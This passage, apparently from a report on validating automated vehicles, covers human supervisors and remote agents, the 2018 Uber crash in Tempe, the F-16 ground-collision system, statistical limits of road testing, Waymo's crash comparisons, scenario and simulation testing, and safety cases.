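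This 70% is an average across different laboratory tasks, not a safety threshold, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. The break-even point for a particular job may be higher or lower. The figure also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. An aid that is right 75% of the time may help a person find faults on a screen, but a car that braked for only 75% of pedestrians would be dangerous. In BMW's example of the blocked motorway lane, the braking function could fail no more than once in two million encounters.

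*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A self-driving car crosses that boundary when it steers around a pedestrian instead of only highlighting the pedestrian on a screen, so these experiments suggest that its supervisor would have the most trouble when the automation fails.

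A supervisor who rarely sees mistakes may catch fewer of them, which can cancel an improvement in the machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor corrects 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 hours. Its developers then reduce the mistakes to one in 10,000 hours, but the supervisor, who now goes years without seeing one, corrects only 80%. A mistake now gets through every 50,000 hours, twice as often as before, even though the car makes a tenth as many. An operator who still assumes 99% after improving the software will underestimate the risk.

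### The backup that Uber had on paper

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. (Uber called her the vehicle operator.) The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the supervisor:

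| Seconds before impact | Car | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
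| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Drives at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it erased the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the supervisor was supposed to recognise the danger and intervene, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

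She had shown that she could respond to a signal about 19 minutes earlier, when an alert told her the system was switching itself off and she took control three seconds later. The alarm before the crash gave her 0.2 seconds to react, far less than even the 0.87 seconds volunteers needed to brake for a red stop sign.

An attentive supervisor wouldn't have needed the alarm. NTSB investigators calculated that such a supervisor would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The supervisor in the car was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

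The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company's fleet had done so about 50,000 times, so she had had plenty of opportunity to learn that nothing usually happened. The investigators cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, and concluded that Uber hadn't taken this risk seriously enough.

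Uber had also removed two other safeguards. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and could have noticed the danger or the phone. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, the Volvo system avoided the woman in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

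The company had evidence that its supervisors weren't always watching. Its managers rarely reviewed the camera recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem, but they still caught 18 people breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. An operator that finds 18 cases with so few checks should assume there are many more and stop relying on the supervisor until it knows how many.

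When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system let the company measure the attention of the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two.

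### When the machine is the backup

In many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, an automated system backs up the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in use since 2014, takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Pilots sometimes pass out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. It intervenes only at the last moment, after a pilot aware of the danger would have acted. The pilot can override it.

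Its developers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing crashes. If the system had repeatedly taken control without good reason, pilots would have switched it off and lost its protection.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons and colleagues, 2016) found that the test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on a recovery manoeuvre like the one they would have chosen themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Ho and colleagues then began interviewing F-16 pilots in operational service, with the first year's results published in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Most of these pilots trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Their trust increased when they heard reports of pilots it had saved, and they tended to attribute faults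 to hardware.

The interviews also raised a concern about the pilot's display, which has two marks that move towards each other as an automatic recovery gets closer. This cue could change how pilots fly, because a pilot who can see exactly how much room is left may be tempted to fly closer to the limit.

Interviews can't establish how often pilots rely on Auto GCAS, and avoiding terrain is an unusually well-defined task because the terrain is fixed. Still, the system is a better model for a safety backup than the human supervisor in Tempe, because long waits between emergencies don't degrade a computer's monitoring. Where run-time assurance of this kind is feasible, it should handle last-second rescues and leave people the decisions they have time to think about. In Tempe, the closest equivalent was the Volvo braking system, which Uber had disabled.

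### Help from a remote desk

Robotaxi companies have moved many of those slower decisions to remote centres. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Gerardo Interiano (2026) of the driverless truck company Aurora replied that remote staff may give information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. He added that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described much the same division of work.

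The advice ranges from checking whether a passenger has left the car to drawing a path around an obstacle. Remote staff also respond to crashes. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said in its reply to Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

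Delays in the connection matter far more for driving than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report in which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey summarised the answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, and one at 65 mph almost nine. The companies disclosed these one-way delays:

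| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. The omission matters for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars remotely. When staff only answer a query from a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters, and a wrong answer is much more dangerous.

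A remote agent gave a robotaxi a wrong answer in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

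Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but the agent was in Michigan. In this case, the car would have been safer without a human backup. The companies' main reassurance is that their software will reject unsafe advice, and the incident exposes a weakness in it. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject the answer to a question it sent to the agent because its own confidence was low.

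### When many vehicles ask at once

Waymo (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. According to Human Progress (2026), China long required roughly one remote supervisor for every three vehicles but has since loosened that rule.

The ratio means little without data on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Waymo did say that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only 6% by 2026, but those percentages don't show how many requests there were.

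Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an answer from a human agent once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy, so 70 are plenty. Then a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights, and 1,000 cars request help in the same minute. The last one waits about seven minutes. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car drives for five minutes before it reaches another dark junction and requests help again, that rate keeps 700 cars moving. The other 300 are stopped at junctions at any given moment until the power returns.

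Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

Companies can prepare for times when remote staff are overloaded or unreachable. Waymo can transfer work between its four centres if one fails, though this adds no capacity when every agent is already busy. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available. Most importantly, a vehicle has to be safe if nobody answers. Aurora's trucks are meant to pull off the motorway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Even safely stopped cars can block a city's streets, so the operator should also send out no more vehicles than its staff could handle on a bad day.

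### What to check before counting on a person

Engineers in the process industries commonly assume that a trained person with a clear alarm and many minutes to act will fail to respond correctly about one time in ten. A supervisor with two seconds and no alarm deserves less trust unless the operator has measured better performance. An operator needs 29 realistic trials without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 90% of a given kind of failure, and 299 to claim that they catch at least 99%.

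Before an operator gives a human backup any credit in a safety case, it should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Which failures is the person supposed to catch?** Credit for responding to an alarm doesn't extend to failures that set off no alarm.
2. **Is there enough time for a slow person?** The operator should compare the time available with the slowest one in 100 responses, or one in 1,000 if a miss could kill, and not with the average.
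3. **Did the trials resemble the job?** Supervisors should face unannounced failures late in a shift, after long periods in which nothing went wrong.
4. **How does the operator know that the person is paying attention?** A policy against phones isn't evidence. Somebody, or a camera system, has to check during the task, and the vehicle should stop if the supervisor doesn't respond.
5. **Could the same event defeat both the person and the machine?** A remote agent who sees the road through the car's own dirty camera is not an independent channel.
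6. **Can the person make things worse?** The operator should count wrong interventions as well as missed ones, and the software should ask for a second opinion before it acts on an answer that would be dangerous if wrong.
7. **How many vehicles could need help together?** The operator should rehearse a power cut or network failure with the staff who would be on duty at the time.
8. **What happens if nobody responds?** If the answer is a crash, the human backup needs a backup.
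9. **What has changed since the last measurement?** Better software, longer shifts and fewer staff can all lower the share of failures that people catch, so each is a reason to measure again.

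## Testing whether the target has been met

The calculation that gave 299 trials for supervisors also applies to fatal crashes and brake failures, but these are so much rarer that testing for them requires an enormous number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be quite high, because the fleet may have been lucky. Testers can limit how high by asking how much luck is believable:

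1. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile, the expected number of deaths in n miles is λn.
2. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of having none is e^(−λn).
3. Testers look for the rate at which this probability is 5%. At any higher rate, fewer than one fleet in 20 would get through n miles without a death.
4. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3.

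After n failure-free miles, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles without a death. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 342 years for a thousand units.

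The test is also hard on good vehicles. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers can expect 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of having none. Testers can be more forgiving if they demand more miles:

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if twice as safe | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 395 million | 31% | 92% |
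| 3 | 646 million | 46% | 99% |

Operators have to choose the row of the table before they start the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that extending a failed test gives a substandard system another chance to pass by luck. Restarting the test does the same if nothing has changed. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts if the company restarts the test after every death.

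The test requires fewer miles at a lower confidence level. ISO 21448 uses the same formula but doesn't specify a confidence level, and its worked example uses 67%. At that level, 92 million miles without a death would be enough to pass, but a fleet whose true death rate was exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

### How far fleets have driven

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not show that software fails rarely enough for life-critical use. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a period without accidents should increase confidence in a system. In their example, an airliner must have fewer than one accident per billion hours, and test flights add almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had that it would meet this target.

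According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, even though another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Showing that software meets even the least demanding SIL 4 target would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure.

The best-known estimate for cars came from RAND in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used a slightly lower human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive for three purposes:

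| Purpose | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Measure a death rate close to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Have an 80% chance of proving that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths is safer | 11 billion | 518 years |

The second figure is so large because a measurement that precise requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven only about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test-driving them before release.

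In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls RAND's estimate of 400 years silly. He argues that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that RAND assumed a small fleet. But the test was supposed to help a company decide whether to release its cars, and a company with 100,000 cars in daily use has already released them.

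By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver behind the wheel), about 200 times Google's total in 2015. At the four million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reports, driving RAND's 275 million miles would take 16 months, but driving its 11 billion miles would take 53 years.

Injuries are common enough for operators to test whether autonomous vehicles reduce them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles of driving would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has driven more than that.

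### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars have had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through March 2026, it reported 220.6 million miles and 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, or 47 fewer. This implies three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The release through June reports 95%, or 55 fewer, which implies three crashes against 58. The intervals below treat the human rates as exact:

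| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

If Waymo's true rate would produce more than 8.8 serious crashes on average over this distance, the chance of three or fewer is below 2.5%. If it would produce fewer than 0.62, the chance of three or more is below 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 58 gives the first interval, which puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate.

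Even at the pessimistic end of the estimated range, Waymo's cars have serious crashes less than a sixth as often as human drivers. That doesn't yet prove the tenfold improvement that Families for Safe Streets demands.

The number of serious crashes didn't rise between March and June, although human drivers would have had about eight more. Late police reports could be part of the reason. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. One more confirmed case would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

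Waymo has still driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the distance too short for a significant result. Its serious category includes deaths, so as many as three of the confirmed crashes could have been fatal, about the same as for human drivers. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate of 1.2. With one death, even one that another driver caused, the data would be compatible with a rate 46% above the human rate.

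Deaths probably fall along with serious injuries, since the same crashes cause both. But a rare fault could keep deaths from falling as much as injuries. If a car almost never hit anyone but failed to brake at all when it did, it would injure few people, but a high share of them would die.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with everybody who drives in the same areas, including drunk people and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think this mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. According to Waymo, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent only about one crash in eight. Waymo's largest reduction is at junctions, where emergency braking does little. Its cars had 15 injury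 crashes with other vehicles there, instead of an expected 404.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

There are no crash rates for sober drivers alone, but if removing drunk drivers lowered the human rate by 29%, as in the earlier example, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to 41. Waymo's three crashes would still be 93% fewer. Whether the comparison is with sober drivers or all drivers matters much less for Waymo than for a machine that is 20% safer than average, where it matters a lot.

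Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways for both and gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cities also have almost no snow. These gaps limit where the results apply more than they weaken the results, which are good evidence about city streets in mild weather but no evidence about freeways in a blizzard.

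A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often has no passengers, which can lower its injury rate without making it drive better, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. Waymo concedes that this explains part of its advantage. But its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't be the main explanation.

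About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figures include no such correction, so doubts about it don't affect them.

Comparing a fleet with the wrong human crash rate can also make it look too dangerous. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet records every crash that any of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. A benchmark based on deaths per mile has the same problem, which is another reason to treat the 250 million miles as a rough figure.

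Waymo's own staff chose the benchmarks and published the results, though the methods have been peer reviewed and the crash reports are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

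Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that people would report. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Results varied widely by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the driverless mileage.

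Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. The IIHS president, David Harkey, considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand can't continue as fleets grow. A regulator could fix much of this by requiring companies to report mileage.

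In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list as Jones's, Koopman (2025) argues that any software update or change in the environment may make earlier experience irrelevant. Better data wouldn't solve this problem. Waymo combines all its rider-only miles from every version of its software and hardware because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The total therefore describes the fleet's history better than it describes the version on the road today.

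The overall conclusion is well supported. No single objection comes close to explaining an 82% reduction in injuries, and the independent study found nearly the same figure with a different method. But the conclusion applies only to one company's cars on the kinds of streets where they have driven, and the company had to deploy them there before it could collect the evidence.

### Testing dangerous moments on purpose

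Developers can gather evidence before release by staging the dangerous moments instead of waiting for them. BMW's example of a blocked motorway lane allowed about 10⁻⁸ missed brakings per hour. To prove this by driving, a developer would need 300 million hours without a miss. But a car meets such an obstacle only once every 50 hours, so almost all of that time would be uneventful. The developer can instead measure the two parts separately:

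- **How often the obstacle appears.** Ordinary recordings of traffic can establish this in a few thousand hours.
- **How often the car fails to brake for it.** The limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so the rule of three requires six million staged encounters without a miss.

If the developer estimates each of the two parts with 97.5% confidence, the product of the estimates holds with at least 95% confidence. The obstacles in the tests must also be as difficult as the real ones, or the second estimate will be too optimistic.

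The United Nations has built its test method for automated vehicles around such scenarios. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe five parts: simulation, tests on a track, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring after release.

Scenario tests suit precise requirements best. If a regulation sets a minimum following distance, a test has a clear pass or fail at every speed. A rule that a car must not cause foreseeable and preventable crashes is harder to test, because the manufacturer first has to show which crashes are foreseeable and which a careful driver could prevent. Some requirements, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse other people, have no agreed measure, so manufacturers can only submit examples and arguments.

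The main weakness of scenario testing is that the tests may leave out some scenarios. By the rule of three, developers who have recorded 100,000 hours of traffic could still have missed a situation that arises once in 33,000 hours. A fleet that drives 12,000 hours a day would meet it about every three days. European projects are linking scenario databases from different countries to reduce such gaps, but researchers haven't agreed on how much coverage is enough.

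A system can also fail in conditions that fall between two tests it passed. A car may brake correctly when another vehicle cuts in 10 or 12 metres ahead, yet fail at 11 metres because its software switches manoeuvres there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* cites work showing that behaviour doesn't always change smoothly between test points, and reports finding no method that guarantees it will.

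### What tracks and simulators leave out

A test track lets engineers repeat a rare emergency with the real car, sensors and brakes. But tracks are much simpler than streets. A dummy crossing an empty road is easier to detect than a child among parked cars, shop windows and other pedestrians. It is also difficult to make several vehicles arrive at the right moment, and engineers can't reproduce the same fog. Nor could they run six million encounters on a track. Tracks are best for checking that the physical car does what its software commands, and for checking simulators.

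A simulator can run six million encounters, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. Suppose that in one dangerous situation in 10,000, the simulator shows the car stopping in time when the real car would crash. More runs would reduce the random error but not the simulator's own error, so the simulation couldn't establish a failure rate below one in 10,000, which is 200 times the target for BMW's braking function.

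Developers therefore have to prove that the simulator is accurate enough for the claim they make. They usually run the same scenarios on a track and compare when the sensors detect the obstacle, when the car brakes and where it stops. Good agreement on a dry afternoon doesn't show that the simulator can reproduce spray from a lorry at night, so the comparisons should cover the conditions in which the developer relies on simulation. Sensors are the hardest part to model. Op den Camp and de Gelder also propose that manufacturers validate the other tools, including the track dummies, the measuring equipment and the software that selects the scenarios.

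Developers can avoid some of the modelling by feeding recordings from real drives into new software. This works well for checking whether an update still detects everything that the previous version did. However, the recorded traffic can't react to the new software. If the software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the driver behind won't slow down in response. Recordings are also much less useful when the hardware changes, because a different sensor resolution, mounting position or amount of vibration can alter what the software detects.

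### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so developers can try to estimate the crash rate from them. For example, they might record the shortest time to a collision in every hour of driving. They then fit a curve to the shortest of these times and extend it to zero, where a crash happens. Åsljung and colleagues tried this on recordings of everyday human driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than counting crashes, but depended heavily on which measure of danger they chose.

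Near misses can be used to estimate crash risk only if crashes are extreme versions of near misses. A car that tends to brake late because it misjudges speed and distance will have many close calls before it hits something. But a car whose perception system fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair may have none, because it drives normally until the collision.

### How much earlier evidence should count

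Before a road test begins, the developers have already analysed the car's failures, tested its parts and run simulations. Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine this evidence with the results of the road test. They start with probabilities for how safe the car might be, called the prior, and revise them as the car drives.

Take a simplified case with only two possibilities. Either the car has a tenth of the human death rate, or a hidden flaw gives it twice the human rate. The engineers' confidence that it is the safe kind changes as follows if nobody dies:

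| Confidence before driving | After 1.3 million miles | After 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.7% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 98.9% |

The first distance, which Google's cars had driven by the end of 2015, hardly changes the engineers' confidence. After 100 million miles, those who started at 90% are almost certain, while those who started at 50% have only reached 90%. Jones quotes Strigini, who considers this approach more realistic than RAND's because no company would put a car on the road without other reasons to believe it safe. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove in practice.

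An optimistic prior can wrongly take the place of evidence. Even the choice between supposedly neutral priors affects how many miles are required. The most neutral choice, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, gives exactly the rule of three and its 250 million miles. Another standard choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts slightly more weight on very low rates and reduces the requirement to 160 million. A developer may also want to count the good record of an earlier model, but a small change in software can greatly change how a car behaves.

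An assessor should therefore ask for the result under a sceptical prior as well as under the developer's own. If the car passes only under the developer's prior, the argument depends on the earlier evidence, and the assessor should examine that evidence instead of the mileage.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including most of those above, and found that none could fully replace it. The methods are most useful together, because they tend to fail for different reasons. But a simulator with a poor model of rain and a track test on a dry day would both miss a sensor that fails in the wet, so an assessor should check that the methods don't all miss the same problem.

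### Why neural networks defeat the older methods

Aviation requires line-by-line tests, which reveal untested code in ordinary software. These tests are much less useful for the neural networks in these vehicles, because a network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single photograph can run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers it acquired in training, and running every line reveals almost nothing about them.

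The older methods also require engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can write that the car must detect pedestrians, but they can't write down everything a pedestrian might look like, so they train a network on examples instead. They can't repair a network the way they repair a program. If they retrain it to recognise people with umbrellas, it may get worse at recognising people with prams, so they have to test everything again.

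To show statistically that a network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 independent test cases without a miss. Thirty video frames of the same man crossing the road are closer to one case than to 30. If developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on the same test images, its score will overstate how well it performs on new ones. And if the images include no wheelchairs, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network can detect people who use them.

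ISO/PAS 8800, the international guidance on AI in road vehicles from 2024, responds by treating the data as part of the design. It asks developers to:

- set safety requirements for the AI component and derive requirements for its data from them, such as which people, weather and lighting the images must include
- analyse how errors in the data, the training or the finished model could lead to a hazard
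- test the component and set out the argument that it is safe enough
- keep checking after release that the argument still holds.

It supplements the standards for malfunctions and sensor limits and doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A manufacturer still has to derive one from the limit for the whole vehicle, as BMW did.

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has developed a similar approach called learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance asks applicants to define the operating domain of the AI component, show that the data represent it completely enough, and control and document the training. They must then verify the trained model, and verify it again once it is running on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model to different hardware can change its answers. EASA also wants evidence of how well test performance will carry over to new data, and explanations that users can understand.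 In November 2025, it proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Both approaches make it harder for a developer to overlook a gap in the data, but neither solves the problem of rare failures, because a complete and well-documented data set can still contain too few examples of a fatal situation. EASA's 2024 guidance also covers only AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A drone piloted by a neural network therefore still needs run-time assurance.

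## Deciding to release, one stage at a time

By the time developers want to release a vehicle, they have simulation results, track tests, road miles, audits and a list of known bugs. Nobody can add these up into one score, because they measure different things. So developers write an argument that connects the evidence to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough, and managers and officials decide whether they believe it. Because that judgment could be wrong, the first release is usually small.

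### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases became widespread after the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write a safety case for each installation. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, the driverless truck company Aurora cites that inquiry and a British defence standard, and explains that no single piece of evidence covers every aspect of safety.

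A small part of the safety case for the hospital shuttle might look like this:

- **Claim:** the shuttle stops for anyone who crosses in front of the hospital entrance.
- **Argument:** it detects people early enough, its brakes can stop it in the distance that remains, and it slows to walking pace if a sensor is dirty.
- **Evidence:** it stopped in all 3,000 staged crossings, it passed brake tests on wet and dry roads, and it slowed down whenever engineers covered a sensor.
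- **Doubt:** every staged crossing used an adult on foot, but many people outside a hospital use wheelchairs or crutches.

The developer has to answer the doubt, for example by staging more crossings, and can keep a supervisor on board until it does. An assessor should also ask whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 successes show only that the shuttle misses no more than about one person in 1,000. If 500 people a day cross in front of it, that still allows about one miss every two days. The developer then has to add something else to the argument, such as a speed limit low enough for people to get out of the way.

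UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this method to autonomous vehicles. It lists the topics a safety case has to cover and mistakes developers often make, and an independent assessor checks the case against the list. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out that a safety case under UL 4600 is never finished, because the developer has to update it with what happens on the road.

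### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may notice evidence of safety more readily than evidence against it. Nancy Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases for this reason. She argues that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft is the standard example of a flawed safety case. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

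Waymo tries to prevent this by dividing the work among different people. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that neither designed nor ran the safety methods writes the safety case. The owners of the methods then check that the team has described the methods correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all the reviewers work inside the company and know that it wants to expand.

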